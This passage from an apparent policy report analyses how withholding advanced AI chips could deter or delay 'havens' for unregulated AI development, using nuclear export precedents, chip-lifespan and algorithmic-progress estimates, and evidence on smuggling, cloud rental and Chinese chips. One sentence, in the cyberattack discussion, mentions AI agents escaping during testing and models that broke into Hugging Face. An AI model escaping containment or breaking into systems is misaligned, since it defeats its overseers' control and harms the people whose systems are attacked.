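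These thresholds assume that a country that complies is certain to keep its access. If the first country thought it had a 10% chance of losing its chips even if it complied, because of a trade dispute, for example, its threshold would rise from 17% to 25%. Supplier states that often change their export rules for reasons unrelated to safety therefore weaken their own threat.

#### Whether suppliers would carry it out

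The government also has to believe the threat, and a threat is less believable if it would be costly to carry out. Under the earlier assumptions, each run in a haven costs the world an expected $1 billion, so four runs cost an expected $4 billion. The supplier states make up about a third of the world economy, so they would bear about $1.3 billion of this if the harm is proportional to the size of each economy.

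Suppose the haven buys $2 billion of chips a year and half of that is profit for companies in the supplier states. Refusing to sell would cost those states $1 billion and prevent $1.3 billion of expected harm, so they would probably refuse. If the haven buys $5 billion of chips, refusing would cost $2.5 billion, and they would be tempted to keep selling. The haven's government can do the same calculation and conclude that p is close to zero.

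The countries that would lose most from a refusal are often the best customers, which is a problem for the proposal. However, supplier states might accept a loss on one haven to discourage others. A refusal also costs much less when chips are scarce, since Nvidia could sell the same chips to another buyer.

Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement more likely by requiring each member to write the trade restrictions into its own law as a condition of certification. Refusing sales to an uncertified country would then be the default, and a government that wanted to exempt a good customer would have to make a political effort to do so. The researchers admit that such an agreement would be harder to launch and that it could unravel if one large market left.

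### What happened with nuclear exports

Nuclear energy is the closest precedent for refusing a technology to countries without safeguards. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. Article III forbids members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a state without recognised nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards cover the material. Belfield says the article bans exports to states that do not comply with safeguards. The text is narrower, since a country could accept inspections of its imported fuel while running a secret programme. If it had not joined the treaty, it could even run an uninspected programme openly.

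India exposed the weakness of export conditions in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions. In 1992 they decided to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, including those it had developed itself. The Secure Chips Agreement resembles the 1992 rule more than Article III, because it makes chip sales depend on how the whole country behaves.

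#### Whether the conditions slowed the spread of weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. Supply conditions explain only part of the difference, because many governments also had alliances that protected them, or decided that a bomb was too expensive or too unpopular.

Suppliers have changed a government's mind in some cases. In the 1970s South Korea agreed to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium for weapons. The United States threatened to withhold finance for a power reactor and to reconsider its wider relationship with South Korea, which cancelled the purchase in 1976. South Korea had a lot to lose, like the country in the top row of the table.

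Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds a similar pattern across many countries. After American laws of the late 1970s made sanctions more credible, countries that depended on the United States became less likely to start a nuclear weapons programme. Sanctions rarely stopped existing programmes, because the governments that went ahead mostly had little to lose from sanctions. If withholding chips works the same way, supplier states should judge the policy by how few havens appear, and should not expect it to change the mind of a government that has already accepted the risk.

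A government can abandon a threat even after writing it into law, as the United States did with Pakistan. It cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and in 1981 Congress allowed aid to resume. Pakistan continued its programme and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Supplying technology under safeguards may also backfire. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes later, especially if they faced military threats. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A country might likewise pass a safety law, buy several hundred thousand chips and then repeal the law. O'Keefe has the same worry about shared benefits, which a country could keep after leaving the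 agreement.

#### The exemption for India

India never joined the NPT and never accepted safeguards on all of its nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group still exempted it from that condition in September 2008, after heavy American lobbying. India kept its weapons but promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, put the civilian ones under safeguards and maintain its pause on nuclear tests.

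Supporters of the exemption could say that it brought more reactors under inspection and that India had a good record of not passing nuclear technology to others. But India was also a large potential market and a useful partner against China. Pakistan wanted similar treatment and did not get it.

The rule still had a considerable effect. The restrictions that followed the 1974 test left India short of uranium and foreign reactors for decades, though they did not make it give up its weapons. The exemption suggests that chip suppliers, too, may drop a condition when a large and friendly country refuses to meet it. A rich third country might reasonably expect the same treatment if it became a haven, which would lower its estimate of p.

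### Where chips differ from nuclear material

Chips are in some ways easier to withhold than dual-use nuclear products. Belfield reports that each dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an advanced chip have only one to three.

Nuclear exporters could often replace each other. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* describes how American and Soviet commercial interests competed to sell nuclear power to developing countries during the Cold War. When the United States stopped supplying fuel to India's Tarapur power station, France took over. But makers of the most advanced chips mostly depend on each other, so a haven could not simply switch from an American design to a Taiwanese factory.

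A chip supplier also keeps its influence longer than a plutonium supplier does, because a haven would have to keep buying new generations of chips, while plutonium stays usable in weapons for decades.

Chips are also harder to control because, as O'Keefe points out, they have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Citizens would notice little if their country went without weapons-grade uranium, but a country without advanced chips could fall behind in medicine, science and business.

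Misuse of chips is also harder to detect than misuse of nuclear material. The IAEA can weigh nuclear material and check that none is missing. It treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and that amount changes little over time. The same chips can train a dangerous model or a safe one, so an inspector who counts them learns little about how developers use them. Developers also need less compute to reach a given ability as methods improve, so an agency overseeing chips would have to keep revising its limits.

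Finally, nuclear suppliers agreed about the danger much more than AI suppliers do. Trager and colleagues note that the recognised nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, while powerful states have more divided interests over AI. Everyone knew after 1945 that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city, but the worst risks from frontier AI are still forecasts, so a supplier that wants to keep selling chips has an easy excuse.

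### Haves and have-nots

The NPT recognises only five states as nuclear powers, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967, and bars every other member from having nuclear weapons. Many governments resent this, particularly because the five also promised to pursue disarmament and still have their weapons. Belfield accepts that critics could likewise call the Secure Chips Agreement an arrogant scheme that divides the world into states that are allowed to have a powerful technology and states that are not.

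He replies that chip controls already exist, affect the whole world market and are supported by both American parties. He wrote in 2024 that existing controls cut China off from advanced chips altogether, while the agreement would at least let an excluded country earn access. This is a good answer for a country that cannot buy chips now, but a poor one for a country that can, because the agreement would add a condition to purchases it already makes.

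A better defence is that countries could change their status. Any state could in principle pass a safety law, whereas no state can now meet the NPT's 1967 deadline. But a small country might lack the experts to run a frontier AI regulator. Trager and colleagues would let the international organisation monitor companies on such a country's behalf, leaving the government to impose any penalties. That would make it easier to qualify, but the country would have to let foreign officials examine local companies.

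Countries may object just as much to who writes the rules. Trager and colleagues want both leading and less advanced AI states on the governing board, but recognise that powerful states may refuse to join without extra influence. O'Keefe wants the countries meant to receive benefits to take the lead in saying what they want. He notes that some people in poorer countries feel the IAEA's benefit-sharing has fallen short of its promises.

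On-chip features could make the inequality worse. A supplier that could switch off chips remotely would have power over hospitals and banks in other countries long after the sale. Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable and considers the main objection political rather than technical. Several governments could share control of the switch, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

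How the agreement treated the United States would show whether it was fair. The country might well fail the agency's checks, but the other members could hardly refuse it chips. The US government could pass a law that met the standard. If it demanded an exemption instead, third countries would have good reason to say the agreement was about American power and not safety.

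## How quickly withholding chips would take effect

Refusing to sell chips to a haven would stop new deliveries, but the chips already there would keep running. The effect in the first few years would therefore depend mostly on how many chips the haven already had and how fast developers elsewhere were adding more.

### Who could cut off the supply

Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, design most advanced AI chips, and Huawei is the largest Chinese designer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Google's chips are also spreading quickly. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A haven that lost access to Nvidia's chips could not simply switch to Google's, because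 the same American law covers both.

A factory then prints the design onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. TSMC runs those machines in Taiwan, and Epoch AI estimates that it does about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication. Samsung and Intel are its nearest competitors. Both began selling products with 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those chips were processors for phones and laptops, and TSMC still makes nearly all AI chips.

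TSMC's share is smaller in broader statistics. Counterpoint Research puts it at 73% of all contract chipmaking, including older and simpler chips, in the first quarter of 2026. Zeng (2026), an analyst at IDC, expects 44% for 2026 under a definition that also counts companies that make chips they design themselves.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18%. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron is American. Samsung had 15% a year earlier, so a company's share can change quickly even without a new competitor.

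The last step is packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC essentially controls the main method, called CoWoS, according to Epoch AI. In 2025 the four American designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor output. Packaging and memory therefore limited the number of AI chips. Zeng reports that TSMC has since raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month, from an estimated 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025.

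A refusal to supply a haven with chips would have to come mainly from Taiwan or the United States, whose law can apply to finished chips wherever TSMC makes them. The Netherlands could stop a haven from building an advanced chip factory, but ASML sells machines to TSMC and does not decide where the finished chips go. South Korea is in much the same position with memory chips.

Withholding chips could take effect almost at once. Nvidia could reassign a country's chips to another customer on the day the US government refused a licence, even if the chips were still in production. TSMC makes a processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before.

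### Whether a haven could stockpile chips

Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date within years or even months, so a company has to keep buying new ones to compete at the frontier. Data from Epoch AI support years rather than months. Epoch looked at five chip designs released since Nvidia's V100 of 2017 and measured how long after release developers kept using each one for frontier models, meaning models among the ten largest at publication. The median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years.

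Those developers stopped using the old chips when they could buy better ones. A haven that couldn't buy better chips might use its old ones for longer, and many would still work. Fortune (2025) reports that eight-year-old Google chips are still running at full utilisation. The blogger Goedecke points out that Summit, an American supercomputer with more than 27,000 V100s, ran from 2018 to 2024. Goedecke also notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100s, a chip from 2020. Summit is stronger evidence than the cloud companies' claims, because those companies have a financial interest in saying that their chips last.

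Some estimates of a chip's lifespan are much shorter. SpaceDaily quotes critics who say two or three years is realistic, and a financial analyst who says that chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three or four years. Those figures are mainly about money, and a chip that has lost 90% of its resale value still runs as fast as it did when new.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains why owners might scrap chips that still work. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a data centre short of power earns more by replacing the old ones. A haven under embargo can't replace its chips, so it only has to cover its running costs, and electricity is a small part of those. An H100 and its share of the cooling use about 1.8 kW, which costs some 14 cents an hour at an assumed 8 cents per kWh. The rent assumed in the worked example, $2.85 an hour, could fall by about 95% and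 still cover the electricity.

Belfield's conclusion still holds for a country that wants to stay at the frontier, because it would have to buy so many chips in advance. Extrapolating from Grok 4 gave a frontier run of about 730,000 H100s for 100 days one year later. If computing power grows fivefold a year, a frontier run two years after that would need about 18 million H100s for the same 100 days, roughly ten times OpenAI's estimated total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for growth, fourfold to sixfold a year, gives 12 million to 26 million. At the H100's release price, 18 million would cost over $600 billion. Newer chips are cheaper for the same computing power, but the order would still be far too large for a small state to afford or to keep secret.

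Stockpiling enough chips for a less ambitious goal is much easier. A country that only wanted to repeat training runs the size of Grok 4's could buy 150,000 chips and some spares, and keep doing such runs for years.

### How fast a haven would fall behind

After a refusal, the haven's compute shrinks as chips fail, while the leading developers' compute keeps growing. If the leaders' compute grows by a factor g each year and the haven loses a fraction d of its chips, then after t years:

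haven's size relative to the leaders = starting ratio × ((1 − d) ÷ g)ᵗ

Suppose the leaders' compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the haven loses 10% of its chips a year. The haven's compute relative to a leader's would fall to 36% of its starting level after one year (0.9 ÷ 2.5 = 0.36) and 13% after two. If the haven began with a tenth as much compute as a leader, it would have 3.6% as much after one year and 1.3% after two.

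The 2.5-fold figure matches Epoch AI's report that the computing power added each quarter has grown by about that much a year since 2024. The model, however, requires the growth rate of total computing power. The two rates converge if the additions keep growing steadily, but the total was growing faster in 2025, when it tripled, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's own compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the yearly growth of compute spending at threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic, so there is little sign that the leading companies have stopped expanding.

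Failure rates are less certain. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from their memory. Tom's Hardware extrapolates this to about 9% of chips a year. An interruption does not always mean a dead chip, so the permanent loss may be lower, at least while the chips are new. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI models running when hardware breaks, cites higher hardware failure rates from IBM of 2% to 5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. At those rates, 22% to 46% of the hardware would fail within a year without repairs.

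| Leaders' yearly growth | Haven's yearly loss of chips | Relative size after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | None | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 2.5× | 10% | 36% | 13% | 5% |
| 2.5× | 46% (no repairs) | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| 3× (world stock in 2025) | 9% | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 4× (OpenAI) | 9% | 23% | 5% | 1% |
| 1.5× (a slowdown) | 9% | 61% | 37% | 22% |

The haven would fall behind mainly because of growth elsewhere. Even if none of its chips ever failed, it would be down to 16% after two years in the first row. Withholding would take effect much more slowly if the leaders grew more slowly, as in the last row. A power shortage could slow their growth, and so could the strict safety rules that developers had gone to the haven to escape.

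### When a haven would reach today's frontier

Falling behind the leaders does not mean that the haven's models stop improving. Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute, and Sastry and colleagues list this among the limits of governing AI through chips. If algorithms need a times less compute each year, and the haven starts with a share s of today's frontier compute, it can match today's frontier after:

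t = ln(1 ÷ s) ÷ ln(a × (1 − d))

If algorithms improve threefold a year and the haven loses 10% of its chips each year, its effective compute grows 2.7-fold a year. A haven that starts with a tenth of today's frontier compute would match today's frontier in effective compute after about 2.3 years, or about 1.4 years if algorithms improve sixfold a year.

Estimates of a, the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year, vary widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the requirement halved about every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds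 to a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025).

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Haven starts with a tenth of frontier compute | Haven starts with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 5.4 years | 10.8 years |
| 2.8× | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 3× | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 4× | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |
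| 6× | 1.4 years | 2.7 years |

Epoch AI's far higher figures do not belong in this calculation, because they measure the cost of using a finished model and also reflect cheaper hardware. It reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

The times in the table assume that the haven obtains the new algorithms. It could get many of them from published papers, open models, or engineers who had worked at a leading laboratory. A developer that moved to the haven would also bring its current methods. But leading laboratories keep many of their methods secret, and a developer cut off from new chips would have less compute for experiments to find new methods. If the haven got only half of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, the threefold gain would become about 1.7-fold and the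 wait would be over five years.

Some algorithms may also help a small developer less than a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested past innovations and found that much of the measured gain came from methods whose advantage grows with compute, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Algorithmic progress for small models had been much slower than earlier estimates implied. A haven with a hundredth of the frontier's compute could therefore take longer than the table suggests.

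Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint because developers increasingly improve their models through efficiency. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a competitive model at a far lower price than its American rivals. But DeepSeek already had a stock of Nvidia chips, so its success is better evidence that a developer can do a lot with the chips it has than that it could have succeeded without them.

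Another objection is that the main source of progress may be changing. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that developers were getting less from ever larger initial training runs and turning to "reasoning" models, which do more computing each time someone uses them. Rules based on the size of a training run could then miss important models, and many more companies might be able to build such models. But reasoning models need chips too, and newer chips may be especially good at running them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power in general. If that growth continued and a haven lost 10% of its chips each year, its capacity relative to the world's would fall to 20% of its starting level after one year and 4% after two.

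### Keeping a haven behind or only delaying it

Both calculations can be right. After two years without new chips, the first example's haven is 13% of its former size relative to the leaders, but it is only a few months from matching the models the leaders had when the refusal began. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe the same pattern in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. As training gets more efficient, more developers can reach a given ability, while those with the most compute use the same improvements to move further ahead.

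Withholding chips can therefore keep a haven behind the frontier for as long as the frontier keeps moving, but it can only delay the haven from developing a model with any particular ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon.

Withholding chips delays a haven by the difference between how long it would take to reach today's frontier without new chips and how long it would take with them. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and the leaders' compute grows 2.5-fold a year. A haven that starts with a tenth of the leaders' compute and keeps buying chips at their pace matches today's frontier after 14 months. If supplier states refuse to sell it chips, it takes 28 months.

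| When the leaders first reach the ability | Haven reaches it if it keeps buying | Haven reaches it if refused | Delay from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 14 months | 28 months | 14 months |
| In one year | 26 months | 52 months | 26 months |
| In two years | 38 months | 77 months | 39 months |

Withholding chips therefore does little to keep existing AI abilities from a haven, but it does much more to delay future ones. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the delay in the first row shrinks to about six months. The last row is the least certain because it assumes the haven keeps up with new algorithms for more than six years.

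Belfield worries that regulated companies would lose competitiveness to developers in havens. That depends on how the two sides' models compare, since customers choose among the models on sale that year. A developer in a haven would struggle to take business from regulated companies once its models were a generation or two behind, unless it charged much less. Withholding chips could remove most of this problem within two years.

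How much a model can help someone make a weapon depends on its absolute ability, so a model that can guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen is no safer because a better one exists elsewhere. Withholding chips would give other countries perhaps a year or two, which would help only if they used the time to improve their defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The danger from cyberattacks depends both on how capable a haven's models are and on how far they lag behind the frontier. A company with a newer model could find and repair its own weaknesses before a developer in the haven had a model able to exploit them. Many hospitals and small firms will not have done this, so an older model would still be dangerous to them. The same applies to agents that escape during testing. With a tenth of the frontier's compute, a haven could probably take two or three years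 or less to train models as capable as the ones that broke into Hugging Face, and some targets would be no better protected by then.

### Refusing before or after the chips arrive

Supplier states would achieve far more by refusing before the haven had its chips, and construction gives them time to act. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips usually arrive at the end of the building work. They estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. A refusal near the end would leave the haven with a building and a power connection but nothing to train on. The haven would still have most of its planned budget, since computing equipment makes up the large majority of the cost.

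After the first delivery, there is much less time to cut off the supply. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 GB200s by December. Each GB200 is much more powerful than an H100, so a haven supplied at that pace would have more than enough chips for the worked example within six months.

If supplier states act only after the haven has 146,000 H100s, those chips could do the 100-day run more than three times a year, and about 12 times over the next four years even if 9% of them failed each year. Each run would be smaller relative to the leaders' runs than the one before, but better algorithms could make the later models much more capable than Grok 4.

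A late refusal to supply chips is also a weaker threat, because the haven's government would keep most of its hosting income at first and lose it gradually as customers left for newer chips elsewhere. A minister facing an election in two years might well accept that loss.

Supplier states that refused early would have weaker evidence of a country's intentions, so they could punish one that had no plan to become a haven. Delivering chips in stages would give them more time to learn what the country intended. A country that received 30,000 H100s every six months would need two years to pass 146,000, and the suppliers could stop deliveries as soon as it let in a developer that was avoiding safety rules elsewhere.

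If an American company ran the data centre, the US government could act through it within days, without waiting for the chips to age.

### Software, spare parts and repairs

Supplier states could try to make the installed chips less useful by refusing to maintain them. Replacement chips are the easiest part to withhold, because a licence requirement for new chips covers them too. Fans, cables and power supplies are much harder to control, since many companies make them.

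Losing repairs would affect when a haven reaches a fixed level of ability more than how far it trails the leaders. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a haven that lost 10% of its chips a year would match today's frontier in 2.3 years. If its chips failed at IBM's rates and nobody repaired anything, it would take between 2.7 and 4.8 years. At the higher failure rate, and with algorithms improving only 1.7-fold a year, the haven would never match today's frontier, because its chips would fail faster than better algorithms could compensate.

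Those are extreme cases, because operators can make many repairs themselves, using working chips from broken servers and spares bought before an embargo starts. Even operators with full access to parts need extra machines. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of errors on an American research system and projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% more capacity to absorb failures. In the worked example, that would be 7,300 to 29,200 more chips. *ReviveMoE* describes software that keeps a model running after a failure without waiting for new hardware.

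Iran's air force is an older example of how long a fleet can last without its supplier. The United States cut off spare parts for Iran's American F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution. Many of the aircraft stopped flying, but Iran kept some in service for decades by stripping others for parts and buying more on the black market. There is no comparably long record of chips running without their supplier's support, though a developer in a haven would need them for only a few years.

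Withholding software updates would give supplier states less influence than withholding parts. Nvidia says that updates to CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips, help older chips stay useful. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) quotes its chief financial officer as saying that chips shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation because of CUDA. But chips keep working without updates, and the developer could stay on an old version, write more of its own code or get a copy of the new version from someone else.

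Withholding security updates could make matters worse, because the haven's data centre would become easier to break into and the model weights stored there easier to steal. Supplier states that withheld chips because they feared the haven would be insecure would have a good reason to let it keep downloading security fixes.

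## How a haven could obtain compute anyway

A haven would fall behind at the speeds calculated above only if withholding chips cut off its supply. It might buy smuggled chips, rent chips in other countries or order from China. It might also manage with less, by building on other developers' published models or by spreading a training run over many small sites. Chinese companies have used smuggled, rented and domestic chips since the United States restricted sales to China in 2022, which gives some evidence of how much each source can provide.

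### Diverted chips

Smugglers have moved far more chips than the 146,000 needed in the worked example. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the low end is about twice the number in the example.

Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. The first method added up publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered the total for allegations that might be false and raised it for unnoticed smuggling. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that becomes public, which Epoch AI put at 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. The second method estimated sales inside China from the number of sellers that reporters had found and the volume each one handled. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the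 second about 700,000. This agreement adds only a little confidence, because both methods draw on some of the same press reports.

The think tank CNAS (2025) made a similar estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Trade figures can differ for reasons other than smuggling, but this gap is very large.

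#### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

Two cases account for about 90% of the chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and no court has yet established the facts of either. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. One of them was a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

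Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the number in the worked example. But in the indictment, prosecutors explicitly claim only that $510 million of servers reached China, which would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents at the same average price. Other passages suggest that they believe at least half of the $2.5 billion of servers got there.

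In the other large case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI counts the remaining 50,000, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, as allegedly missing. This evidence is weaker than an indictment, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

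US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's police found no offence, though they warned the former chief executive and barred her from re-entering the country. The company denies wrongdoing. US authorities had disclosed no charges as of November 2026, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, but their criminal investigation continues.

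The confirmed quantities are much smaller. The one case that Epoch AI's list links to a plea deal, Hao Global, involved 1,776 H100s, or about 1% of what the example requires.

#### Whether smuggling would work for a haven

A haven would have to obtain about as many chips as the largest alleged smuggling network handled, and then use them all for one developer. China's smuggled chips went to many buyers, often a few hundred at a time. Smuggled chips can also cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which would raise the cost of the chips in the example from about $5 billion to between $7.5 billion and $10 billion.

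The shipments would be hard to keep secret. If the chips arrived in ten separate consignments, each with a 25% chance of being discovered, investigators would have a 94% chance of learning of at least one. But they might learn of it only after the chips had arrived, and the haven's government would have no reason to help recover them. Singapore's police took part in an on-site check at Megaspeed, but a haven could refuse to allow one.

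Smuggling could therefore support a training run like Grok 4's if most attempts succeeded. But it is a poor way to keep up with frontier AI development, where training compute grows about fivefold every year.

Rewarding people who report smuggling could reduce the supply of smuggled chips. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected for illegal chip exports, and has sent it to the House of Representatives. On a $100 million fine, an employee who reported the scheme could receive $10 million to $30 million, which may be more than a smuggler could afford to pay for the employee's silence.

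### Rented chips

A developer who rents chips abroad doesn't have to import them. Chinese companies were renting about a million H100-equivalents in late 2026, roughly seven times the number in the example. At the rent assumed earlier, a haven's developer could do the whole run for $1 billion.

If the compute were rented abroad, the haven would provide only a legal home for the company, much as a tax haven does. The training would take place in another country, which could require a safety review for any large run in its data centres. A legal home might be enough today, when almost no country regulates training itself, but it would be worth much less if the countries with spare chips began to regulate it.

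#### What a cloud provider can find out

Cloud providers could refuse to serve a developer from a haven if they knew who it was. Banks already have to check their customers' identities, and Ansari describes a similar system for compute, in which providers would verify who owns and runs a company and ask what it wants the chips for. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, called for American providers to verify foreign customers' identities.

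Providers already track the type and number of chips each customer uses, the hours, the network connections and the power, because they need this information for billing. Those records can show that a customer is probably training a large model. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, software using such signals recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The tests used cooperative customers, and nobody has systematically measured how well the software works when a customer tries to disguise the training.

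But a provider cannot easily tell whether a customer is acting for somebody else, or whether a developer has tested its model for dangerous abilities. It also sees only the chips it rents out. If every provider had to report any customer who used more than 35 million chip-hours, a tenth of the total in the example, a developer could avoid being reported by renting about 12,000 chips from each of twelve providers and using 29 million chip-hours at each. A regulator that received all the providers' records could add up the chip-hours, but only if the providers were in countries that shared the data and the customer's identity was clear in each case.

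Finding twelve suitable providers would also be hard. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so the US government could block access to most of the market by ordering them not to serve the haven's developers. The US restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in November 2026 and could extend the restriction to a haven. Until it did, renting would be the easiest way for a haven's developer to do a frontier training run.

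### Chinese chips

The United States has much less legal control over chips that China designs and makes for itself. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

A rough calculation gives the number of chips. The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, two-thirds of them added that year. If additions grew 2.5-fold in 2026 and Nvidia made two-thirds of them, Nvidia would ship about 24 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output would then be just under 1 million at most, and the worked example would take about 15% of that.

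The individual chips are much slower than Nvidia's. Huawei says the Ascend 950, its new chip for 2026, will perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That is about half the speed of an H100 and less than a quarter of the speed of Nvidia's B200, which was already on sale in 2025. A developer would need about 290,000 Ascend 950s to replace 146,000 H100s, with more network connections between them and more parts that could fail.

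Such a cluster is possible. Huawei's site at Horinger has an estimated 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish the example's run in 146 days instead of 100 if its chips worked as efficiently as Nvidia's, though they may well not. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei was aiming to make 400,000 Ascend 910 chips in 2025, but that high defect rates made large-scale training on them harder. Many developers also shared the supply.

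Shortages of memory and fabrication capacity limit how fast Huawei can expand. US controls restrict the sale of high-bandwidth memory to China. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, Chinese factories also have to make advanced processors with older equipment, which takes more steps and produces more defective chips. Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon design AI chips too, but they face the same shortages.

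Without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, according to Epoch AI. If Nvidia's output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, Huawei's own output would grow by only about half in two years. A haven that relied on Huawei would be almost as certain to fall behind as one with no supplier.

#### Whether China would sell to a haven

One early attempt to sell Ascend chips abroad involved Malaysia, where a deputy minister announced in May 2025 that the country would deploy 3,000 of them. Her ministry soon withdrew the statement, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. The 3,000 chips would have provided at most 2% of the compute in the example.

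China's own chip shortage is the best reason to expect that it would not supply a haven on a large scale. Chinese companies rent chips abroad because they cannot get enough at home, and they would object to losing 15% of Huawei's output to a foreign data centre. The government could address this objection by letting them rent the exported chips, but the haven would then have fewer for other customers.

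China's AI rules would be less of an obstacle, because they would not cover a model that a haven's developer sold only outside China. Chinese officials might still worry about an uncontrolled model that attacked Chinese computers or helped terrorists. Because its economy is large, China would bear far more of the harm than the haven would.

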